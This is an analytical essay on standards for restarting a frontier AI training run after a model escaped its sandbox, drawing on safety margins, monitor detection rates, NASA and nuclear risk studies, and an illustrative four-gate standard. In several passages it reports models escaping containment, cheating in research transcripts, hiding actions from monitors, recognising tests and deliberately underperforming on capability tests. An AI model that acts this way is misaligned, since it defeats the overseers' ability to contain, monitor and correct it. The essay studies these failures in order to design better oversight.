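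| Safety margin | Lasts, if ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| 100 times | 53 months | 31 months | 27 months |

A developer that set a fourfold margin in November 2025, using that month's estimate, would have expected it to last until early 2027. By February 2026, the same margin looked likely to run out in late summer. Increasing a margin from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles how long it lasts. Progress also comes in jumps. With a four-month doubling time, a model three times above the trend would use up more than six months of a fourfold margin at once, leaving less than two.

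The doubling time seems fairly reliable. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give 4.2 months. The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and both new models solved nearly all of them, even though AISI had limited how much text the models could produce.

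These measurements may not carry over to a sandbox. AISI's larger exercises, which simulate company networks, had no active defences, so a model might do worse in a monitored environment. But a model could escape with a success rate far below 80 per cent. A model that reliably completes 16-minute tasks will occasionally complete a much longer one, and the invented training run gives it 1,000 attempts.

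A model's abilities can also jump without a new release. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that, in 3 of 10 attempts, completed a simulated attack no model had completed before. A developer that tested its sandbox only against the earlier checkpoint would have tested it against a weaker attacker, even though both checkpoints have the same name.

### Safeguards improve too

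Misuse safeguards, which stop users from getting dangerous help, have improved quickly in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a general way past the first system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. This roughly fortyfold increase equals a doubling about every five weeks, much faster than hacking ability has grown.

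But two systems are too few to show a trend. Biology is one of the most heavily defended areas, the first system was broken through a publicly known weakness, and AISI has found a way past every system it has tested. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated method of attacking the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may no longer be a good measure of their strength. The comparison also used a human attacker, who does not become more skilled when a company trains a better model. During a training run, the attacker is the model itself, so any improvement in the model also makes the attacker more capable.

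More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them.

Stronger models can do some of that work. OpenAI expects its models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, and considers this crucial for its safeguards to keep up. The autumn red-teaming supports the idea. A defender can give its agents the code, let them attack first, and fix the holes they find before training starts. But the attacker needs only one hole that the agents missed. If the defending agents are copies of the model they guard against, they may well miss the same holes.

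Models may also help with alignment. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked how alignment research could keep up with the models' rapid improvement. In August, the company published a larger experiment in which Claude worked on ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude read the literature, proposed training methods, then tested and revised them. It closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception it averaged 85 per cent, while six experienced researchers averaged 20. The comparison favours Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not test and revise their proposals.

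The finding most relevant to later models is that a weaker model could improve a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If this works generally, a developer could align its next model using one it already trusts.

However, Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model goes through when a paused run restarts. Its monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Claude's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning, and warns that future models' misbehaviour might not. Automated alignment research is therefore easier to trust while researchers can still read the model's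 reasoning.

Newer models behave better in some tests. When Anthropic re-created the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always said first that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations. Mythos 5 was also the most willing of all the models tested to cross such boundaries. The newer models therefore look better partly because Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and a developer cannot count on each new model being better aligned than the last.

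### Which side is gaining?

OpenAI's experience in 2026 can look like a case of safeguards falling behind the models. It hardened its environments in August, but a model got out in September, and agents got out again during the red-teaming that followed. METR and Redwood Research also reported that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors.

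But the September escape started with a configuration error, which a less capable model might also have used if it had kept trying. OpenAI had only begun to put its new security requirements in place in August. The later discoveries may also have come from people looking harder, in which case the defences were improving as the list of known flaws grew.

A developer could get a clearer answer by testing both an old and a new model in both an old and a new sandbox. The figures in this invented example are the agent-hours each model needs to escape.

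| | Old sandbox | New sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 400 |
| New model | 20 | 80 |

A new sandbox might take any model four times as long to escape as the old one, while a new model escapes any sandbox five times as fast as the old model. If the old model needed 100 hours to escape the old sandbox, the new model needs 80 hours to escape the new one. The developer is then worse off than before, even though the engineers could truthfully announce a fourfold improvement. If each new model took longer to escape its sandbox than the previous model took to escape its own, the defence would be gaining. Developers could compare monitors in the same way, using detection rates. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison for containment.

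### Tying the threshold to the model

A threshold for restarting therefore has to specify which attackers to use. A rule that a sandbox must withstand 500 agent-hours of attack becomes easier to pass over time if the developer keeps using the same agents. If the rule requires attacks by the strongest model the company has, including the latest checkpoint of the paused run, the test gets harder as models improve. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra's resistance to misuse, repeating attacks from earlier testing and then running new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

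If training goes well, the run will produce a model stronger than any now available. The developer has to cover the difference with a safety margin and say when that margin runs out.

Existing rules adjust to capability only in large steps. Astra has already reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two capability levels. A model ten times as capable would still be at that level, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself how much stronger the safeguards should be.

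In their first policies, companies tried to keep up by setting intervals for testing. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required new capability tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months in October 2024.

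Setting test intervals in months was useful because people can get more out of a model without training it on a larger scale. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Intervals based on compute covered growth in the model itself, but they suited pre-training better than the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in 2026. If a reinforcement-learning run uses half as much computation as pre-training did, the total rises by only 50 per cent, too little to require a test under any of the three policies. That increase would use up the 10 per cent buffer in the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues about five times over. The policies' compute intervals ranged from twofold to sixfold, which also suggests that nobody knew how much extra danger a given increase in computation would bring.

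An interval in months is easier to match to a safety margin. If a developer tests every t months and the doubling time is T months, the margin has to be at least 2^(t/T). With a four-month doubling time, testing every three months requires a margin of about 1.7. Doubling the interval squares the required margin, so testing every six months requires about 2.8.

These policies set dates for testing what a model can do. An expiry condition is stricter because the safeguards must pass their tests again too. In the invented case, permission might last for 100,000 episodes or six weeks, whichever came first. It would end sooner if a checkpoint solved a hacking task that the tested model could not, or if anyone changed the sandbox's settings.

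A condition based on capability works only if the developer tests often. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra's cyber abilities within days of the evaluations behind it, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If it had tested only once a quarter, it might have trained and used the model for weeks without knowing about those abilities. The test also has to be hard enough that a more capable model scores higher. The newest models already solve nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so a permission tied to those tasks might never expire, however capable the models became, unless it also had an end date.

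## Is a number fixed in advance better than a judgement made at the time?

A number fixed in advance holds up better under pressure than an unaided judgement, but people who decide at the time can respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure. Both sides of the argument can draw on decades of experience in medicine, spaceflight and nuclear power, but on very little from AI.

### Choosing the limit before it hurts

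Before a pause, a strict limit costs a developer almost nothing, so its staff can choose one based on the danger. Once development has stopped, each week costs money and helps competitors, which gives the same staff a reason to judge the evidence good enough to restart. A developer that wants its limit to reflect the danger should therefore choose it before the pause. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss this problem, known as motivated reasoning, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024).

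In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to the newsletter thezvi. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who committed himself in advance by having his crew tie him up and refuse to untie him. A company that writes a number into its own policy can later delete it, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The number still helps a little, because outsiders can see a company lower it from 99 to 95 per cent but cannot see a committee becoming easier to satisfy.

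A number also gives rival developers something to agree on. No developer wants to stay paused while others train, so each would be more willing to wait if the rest had to meet the same condition. Rivals would need to check whether that condition had been met. They can't check a developer's confidence, so a measured value is the obvious candidate.

Regulators and developers accept much of this. The EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable thresholds and requires signatories to explain how these guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, calls thresholds "an essential element" of frontier AI safety frameworks but admits that they are hard to set (*FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

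Setting the same number for every company would be of little use unless they all used the same test, because the company that staged the easiest escape attempts would probably restart first. Outsiders also need to see the test records, which OpenAI did not release for its restarts in 2026.

### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have compared rules with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the rules have usually done at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, each comparing professionals' judgement with a formula or statistical table. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the remaining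 studies, the two were about equally accurate.

The strongest case for rules comes from Grove and Meehl, who write in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that combining evidence by rule is "almost invariably equal to or superior" to combining it by expert judgement. If they are right, and a restart decision consists of combining evidence, then a rule should decide restarts at least as well as a meeting of executives.

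Later studies found smaller differences. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only a "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In a trial with patients who had injured themselves, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* found no reliable difference between a statistical model, which was right 67 per cent of the time, and therapists, who were right 63 per cent of the time.

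The same trial found no sign that therapists were more accurate when they felt more confident, or that they improved as they treated more patients. The finding may not apply to AI engineers, but it should trouble a company that would restart development when the people in charge feel confident.

The argument is weaker for restarts, because a prediction formula needs a track record. Researchers can fit a formula for relapse to hundreds of patients whose later history they know. Developers have restarted frontier training after an escape only a few times, and no restart has ended in a catastrophe that could show them which test scores matter. A limit of 99 per cent detection is therefore somebody's judgement, not a formula of the kind that Grove and his colleagues studied. A model might also study the limit and adjust its behaviour to it, which patients don't usually do with a formula.

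Meehl himself described the best-known exception to his view. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. In the invented case of the paused training run, where the monitor caught 499 of 500 staged attempts, the hole that the red team found yesterday is the same kind of exception. But Meehl worried that experts think they see such exceptions far too often and overrule good formulas for bad reasons. Executives who want to restart would be tempted to do the same whenever the number meant they had to wait.

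The research applies best to the parts of the decision that have a track record. A developer can drill its shutdown procedure a thousand times and count the failures, and there is little reason to think an engineer's impression of those drills would be more accurate than the count. But nobody can count how often future models will find a way to escape that no earlier model looked for.

### What NASA did with its numbers

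Standards can slip when people decide case by case. Feynman saw this happen at NASA when he served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how reviewers treated a safe flight with a known flaw as evidence that they could accept the same flaw, or a slightly worse one, on the next flight. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A limit fixed in advance ought to prevent this, because a lucky flight doesn't change the limit.

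NASA set such a limit for its engines but loosened it anyway. The original rule seems to have been that NASA would certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When the earliest cracks in one set of turbine blades appeared at 1,375 seconds (adjusted for power level), NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. Keeping the factor of two would have made the limit less than 690 seconds.

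Finally, officials stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that had broken completely. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition. He conceded that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be harmless, but NASA did not know this. An AI developer could do the same by counting an escape only if the model reaches the live internet.

NASA's managers also put the chance of losing the whole vehicle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost two Shuttles in the first 113 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about 31 per cent on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 1.6 million on the managers' figure.

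Critics of numerical thresholds can fairly cite this as a case of people setting a number to suit themselves. The managers' estimate would easily have met a limit of 1 in 10,000 per flight. But the NASA officials whom Feynman quotes had rejected "numerical probability usage" for crewed flight and preferred "engineering judgment". A range safety official had given them a record of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought extra care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

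The managers' 1 in 100,000 was a judgement written as a number, and a count of past failures would have corrected it. A resumption standard should include the source of each figure, because a detection rate from 500 staged attempts and a probability that someone proposed in a meeting can look equally exact.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If restarting a run depends on a score, people will work to improve the score. Some ways of improving it do not reduce the danger, so the score becomes a worse guide than it was before anyone depended on it. Koessler and colleagues warn of a version of this problem, in which companies may produce artificially low estimates of risk.

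A training process can cause the same problem without dishonesty. Suppose a model makes 1,000 unsafe attempts in a test, and the monitor flags 900. The developer then penalises flagged attempts during training, which eliminates 99 per cent of the attempts the monitor can detect and none of the others. The monitor now flags nine, so the developer easily meets a limit on flagged attempts. But the model still makes 109 unsafe attempts and the monitor misses 100 of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent.

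The model in this example has become safer, since it makes about a ninth as many unsafe attempts as before, but the developer would be wrong to believe the hundredfold improvement. The result would be worse if training taught the model to hide some attempts instead of abandoning them.

A developer can limit the damage by keeping the deciding test out of training. This works less well when the training tasks resemble the test, because the model can learn to do well on it without having seen it. It also fails if staff try ten training methods and keep whichever one passes, since they are then selecting for the score. A developer needs at least one test that it has not used to train the model or to choose a training method, and it has to replace that test after a few uses.

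### The reactor study that nobody could check

A single figure for risk can look more certain than it is, so that people who compare it with a limit treat a guess as a measurement. Any danger the analysts left out also counts as zero in the total. Critics raised both objections to the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full estimate of accident risk at American nuclear plants.

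The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, an official who supported the study, had asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied wildly. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The analysts had exaggerated the danger by ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, but had probably also understated it by underestimating failures with a common cause. The reviewers were certain only that the error margins were too narrow, in general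 "greatly" so, but could not say by how much.

The reviewers also judged that no such study can be mathematically complete. Analysts can try to show that they have omitted only small risks, but the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were as negligible as the study had concluded. The calculations were so hard to follow that other experts had struggled to check them.

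The electricity industry defended the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that its average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could not be as much as four times too low. If those factors apply to core melts, the true chance was between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 240,000 per year. The NRC's later benchmark of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so even the study's defenders could not have used it to show that reactors met the benchmark. They also thought the published error bars were 13 times too small.

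After the review, the NRC announced that it did "not regard as reliable" the study's figure for overall risk, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Its staff became wary of all risk estimates. Two months later, a small coolant leak and a series of operator errors destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident revived interest in its methods, according to the NRC.

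Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC was ignoring the study's findings about which accidents mattered most. They objected to using its totals to judge whether reactors were acceptable, but wanted the NRC to use the method more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The study was therefore a good guide to where to look for trouble, but a poor basis for declaring reactors safe. A paused AI developer could likewise use a risk estimate to decide where to look for trouble long before it could justify using one to declare its AI safe.

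### Thresholds that inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because risk thresholds are hard to evaluate. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions for now without determining them, and say these thresholds could play a more direct part if estimates improve. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to define how much risk is too much.

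For a restart, a developer would have to adapt the proposal, since repairs to a sandbox do not change what the model can do. It could derive a safeguard threshold instead. In the invented run of a million episodes, the developer expected ten breaches. If it will tolerate only 0.01 uncontrolled ones, it can fail to stop just 1 breach in 1,000:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

The developer now has a figure it can test with a few thousand staged breaches, and a reason for choosing 99.9 per cent over 99. But the figure depends on the estimates behind it. If containment fails in 1 attempt in 10 rather than the estimated 1 in 100, the developer can meet its 99.9 per cent threshold and still run ten times the risk it meant to allow. A safeguard threshold derived this way needs a margin for such errors, and choosing its size takes judgement.

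Requiring that the estimate "inform" the decision is also a weak constraint. At Davis-Besse, one official ignored the NRC's risk estimate and others largely relied on it. A company could calculate its risk carefully, find it too high, restart anyway, and claim that the calculation had informed its decision. The proposal gives more protection if the company must publish its reasons whenever it departs from the estimate.

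Later work has not supplied the missing values. An OECD account of discussions at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cautions against the analogy with nuclear power and aviation. Regulators in those industries use precise probabilities, but participants saw difficulties in setting similar limits for AI. Schuett, who had co-written the original proposal a year earlier, wrote with Choi and colleagues in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

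### Who has to prove what

The incidents of 2026 led to a public dispute over what a developer should have to prove. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks containment failures are engineering problems with causes that engineers can find and remove, so a company that has done this and improved its process can carry on. "It's as simple as engineering," he told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview published on 23 September, according to Zinner. Huang also said that companies should not ship products until they are under control, and he welcomed outside auditors. He wanted laboratories to devote far more computing power to testing, even if this raised the total needed to develop a model tenfold. Nvidia has a financial interest in this advice because it would sell many of the extra chips, but that does not make the advice wrong.

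The escape of 20 September fits this view only in part. Engineers found and fixed the configuration error. But OpenAI reported that its training process had "already correctly penalized this behavior", so there was no obviously faulty grader to repair. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned that autumn, said of alignment on Klein's programme, "I think it's a science problem" (quoted in thezvi). He meant that developers do not yet know how to solve it, however hard they try. If he is right, a developer can fix its sandbox by ordinary engineering but has no comparable way to fix the model's dispositions.

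Klein argued in September that developers should have to show that AI capable of improving itself is safe before they pursue it. Zinner extends this requirement to restarts after a containment failure. It is at least as reasonable there, because the developer's earlier assurances have just proved wrong.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit on escapes is 1 in 1,000 attempts, and a repaired sandbox has had no escapes in 300. The true rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100, so neither side can show whether it is above or below the limit. The run stays paused if the developer has to prove that the rate is below the limit, but restarts if critics have to prove that it is above. Klein's demand still needs a limit, since nobody can prove that a system is simply "safe".

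Sean Heelan, a critic of OpenAI's approach quoted in the newsletter thezvi, would set that limit at zero. He argues that developers should run reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is difficult, that is their problem. No number of clean trials can establish a rate of zero, so in practice his rule would require physical isolation. The newsletter's author would accept some expected damage if the developer could easily afford it and paid for it, but not if the damage had no upper bound. That distinction is sensible for small breaches, but a developer can seldom know beforehand that a breach will stay small.

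Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, but he doubts that rules are enough. He wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and examine company culture. He argues that human error is inevitable, so a laboratory needs layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, which a company rushing from one launch to the next will not provide. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he also expects models to recognise alignment tests and adjust their behaviour to score well, so a company could meet a numerical standard without being safe.

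OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the core of Robinson's criticism, that the AI field has not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields.

NASA's engine rule supports Robinson's view, because managers who wanted to fly found ways to reinterpret it. But nuclear power and aviation, the industries he wants laboratories to imitate, have extensive written rules as well as careful habits. Culture is also harder to inspect than a test result. The owner of Davis-Besse had to pay outsiders to assess its safety culture, whereas a paused AI developer that cites its good culture is asking to be trusted. An engineer at a company in a hurry can object more effectively if she can point to a number her managers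 agreed to beforehand.

### Objections that also apply to judgement

Several of the objections to numbers apply at least as strongly to a meeting of executives with no written criteria. Executives can lower their standard to suit themselves, perhaps without noticing. Feynman could reconstruct how NASA had loosened its engine rule because the rule contained running times. That would have been harder if the reviewers had recorded only that they were satisfied.

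The lack of a track record is no reason to prefer judgement either, because executives have had as little practice at restarting dangerous AI systems as anyone has had at writing formulas for it. An executive who says only that she is confident avoids false precision, but she is still uncertain and hasn't indicated how wrong she might be. Lewis and colleagues could criticise the error margins in the reactor study because its analysts had published them.

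A number is more likely than a judgement to become unreliable once it is a target. Staff can learn which arguments persuade the chief executive, just as they can learn how to pass a test. But training can also easily push a model towards a known score, whereas no training process adjusts a model over a million episodes to please the chief executive. Judgement helps only if the executives look at evidence other than the score, because a corrupted score will mislead them too.

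The objection about unmeasured dangers applies to any number, at least when the decision rests on a number alone. A person who learns of a new danger can act on it, but a rule about detection rates does not account for it. Judgement loses this advantage when nobody has noticed the danger. The NRC's calculation did not include the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and the officials who relied on their own judgement did not know about it either.

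People also have to use the freedom that judgement gives them. In the invented case, the people at the chief executive's meeting were free to consider the hole found the day before, but they restarted the run anyway.

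## How could numbers and judgement be combined, and who would check?

A developer can combine numbers and judgement by making passing test scores necessary for a restart but not sufficient. If a safeguard fails its test, the run stays paused, however confident the executives are. If every safeguard passes, named people still have to decide whether anything the tests missed is a reason to wait. In the invented case, the chief executive could not have restarted the run on Monday with a score of 490 out of 500. Even with a score of 499, the head of safety's worry about yesterday's hole could still have been a reason to wait.

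OpenAI, SaferAI and academic safety engineers have each proposed parts of a design that combines numbers and judgement. Outside checking is less developed. None of the reviewers that AI companies have invited in or plan to create appears to have the power to delay a restart.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, three days before it ended its pause. It divides them into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

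Many of the technical recommendations are good engineering even without numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check training tasks for flaws, and graders to penalise a model that exploits them. Developers should red-team every service the model could access, including the stored copy of the web it trains on. They should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust them after an escape.

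The clearest call for numbers is for "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested, but choosing a value would be difficult. On the scale Li and colleagues used, a limit of 0.75 would have blocked all 12 models they tested, and a limit of 0.9 would have blocked none.

Most other questions are left to judgement. OpenAI recommends heavy investment in sandboxes, for example, but the senior managers who review the safety case have to decide when a sandbox is good enough. IT之家 lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them, and each can veto the run.

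Giving several people a veto makes an unsafe restart less likely, but it also increases the chance of refusing a safe one. Suppose each of three managers would approve an unsafe restart 30 per cent of the time and refuse a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If they judged independently, all three would approve an unsafe restart only about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one would refuse a safe restart about 27 per cent of the time. In practice they read the same document and work for the same chief executive, so they will often make the same mistake and approve an unsafe restart more than 3 per cent of the time.

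OpenAI would also make the managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and would include both in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to be careful, though the same reviews presumably also reward finishing the model.

IT之家 reports a recommendation that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody did acknowledge the alert. A person began reviewing it three minutes after the system raised it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run still continued for more than two hours. An automatic version of OpenAI's August rule would work better, because it would stop the run after 30 minutes unless somebody had recorded why the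 alert was false.

OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases "as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power" because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. Evidence about one model may therefore not cover what the next can do. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer that wanted to restore its employees' access to a paused model would need a separate standard.

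On the day it published them, OpenAI also said it would continue training only after improving its safeguards, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). The improvements included live monitoring and security strong enough to contain its models. This was more specific than its earlier promise to wait until it was confident. An outsider with access could check whether live monitoring exists, but OpenAI gave no measure of how strong the security must be.

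### Paired thresholds

SaferAI's 2025 risk-management framework pairs capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds. A developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a hacking benchmark, and a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold of its own.

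An invented set of pairs for containment might look like this:

| Longest hacking task the model reliably completes, in expert time | Red-team attack the sandbox must withstand | Share of staged escape attempts the monitor must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 agent-hours | 95% |
| 8 hours | 1,600 agent-hours | 99% |
| 40 hours | 8,000 agent-hours | 99.9% |

During a pause, the model's ability stays the same, so the developer knows which row applies and can work on the other two columns until they meet that row's requirements. Once training resumes, the permission expires when a checkpoint reaches the next row. This works only if the developer tests often enough to notice.

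The weak point is the link between the table's columns. Deciding that a model capable of eight-hour tasks needs a sandbox that withstands 1,600 hours of attack is, at present, close to a guess. The requirements also stop rising at the last row, so a model that can do 400-hour tasks would face the same ones as a model that can do 40-hour tasks. Finally, a model that deliberately did badly on the hacking tests would stay in a lower row, with weaker safeguards than it needs.

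OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has the same structure. InfoCom reports that the company wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on how well developers can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. That is sensible, because developers would have to show that the safeguard most likely to weaken works.

The measure of capability, perplexity, is less convincing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without moving it closer to the limit.

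### Safety cases that begin before the tests

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without the methods that make it useful. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power begin the case when they begin the design and keep revising it until they decommission the system. In most of the AI work they review, developers make the case only near release.

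The criticism is less fair to some papers, such as the one by Buhl and colleagues, which applies safety cases to development as well as release and counts training and the addition of safeguards as development. But the criticism applies well to restarts. A developer that reports only how long its red team attacked the repaired sandbox has not explained why the sandbox had a route to the internet or why the model was inclined to use it.

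Under the paper's approach, a developer would list the hazards and remove those it can, for instance by disconnecting a service the training run does not need. For each remaining hazard, it would reduce its likelihood or severity, perhaps by adding a second layer of isolation or moving passwords out of reach. It would then record the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" would either accept that risk or commit more resources to reducing it. A log would list every hazard and the person responsible for dealing with it.

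The paper criticises a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first papers on AI safety cases, that developers should turn successful arguments into "hard standards". Safety cases are supposed to adapt to the system and its setting, and a fixed rule cannot do that. This counts against a resumption standard that consists only of numbers.

Yet the paper also recommends that AI developers consider something like safety integrity levels, which are numerical, though it notes that safety engineers have long had reservations about them. Engineers assess the risk to decide how much a protective system must reduce a danger, and that determines the level the system must meet. At the strictest of the four levels in general industrial use, a system that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. This recommendation is compatible with the paper's other position, because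 a number calculated from the hazards of a particular run can change when the hazards do.

Catastrophic risks are harder to handle. According to the paper, if a system has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. The paper suggests using the British principle that an owner may stop adding safeguards once the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the harm were infinite, no safeguard could cost too much, and the run would stay paused for good. Someone would have to put a finite value on the harm before a restart could be allowed under this principle.

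Safety engineers use the phrase "paper safety" for a safety case written to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the related complaint that safety cases damage people's reasoning, and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. A simple precaution for a restart is to date the document, because a case finished after the run has resumed cannot have informed the decision.

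The paper's example outlines an argument about two dangers, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It does not cover a sandbox that has just failed. Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate safety case for each stage of training, since a fault from one stage can cause trouble in another. The same objection applies to OpenAI's guidelines, which cover only one stage. However, the case for a restart needs some limit on what it covers, or the developer would have to justify its entire history before resuming a single run.

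### An illustrative standard

The following standard is an illustration. No company or regulator has adopted it, and the values are debatable. It applies when a developer wants to resume reinforcement learning in an environment from which a model has escaped. All four gates must be passed:

| Gate | Required result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | No escape in 5,000 agent-hours since the last repair | The developer's strongest model and the latest checkpoint of the paused run attack an isolated copy of the environment |
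| Single mistakes | No escape when any one setting is wrong | Engineers introduce 100 configuration errors, one at a time, and let the agents attack after each |
| Detection | At least 99% of escape attempts flagged within 15 minutes, with 95% confidence, and no more than 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless episodes | 500 new staged attempts, of which the monitor may miss one, mixed with ordinary training episodes |
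| Complete stop | Within 30 minutes of the first unauthorised action in at least 95% of cases, with 95% confidence | 59 unannounced drills of the whole chain, from monitor to shutdown, with no failures |

The last gate requires 59 drills because a system that works only 95 per cent of the time would have a less than 5 per cent chance of passing that many in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The gate on single mistakes is based on the single-failure rule from aircraft design.

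Passing the gates allows the developer to consider a restart. Its managers must then answer four questions in writing:

- Do the engineers know what caused the escape, and have they looked for the same cause in other environments?
- What might the model have learned from escaping, and should training continue from the latest checkpoint, an earlier one or not at all?
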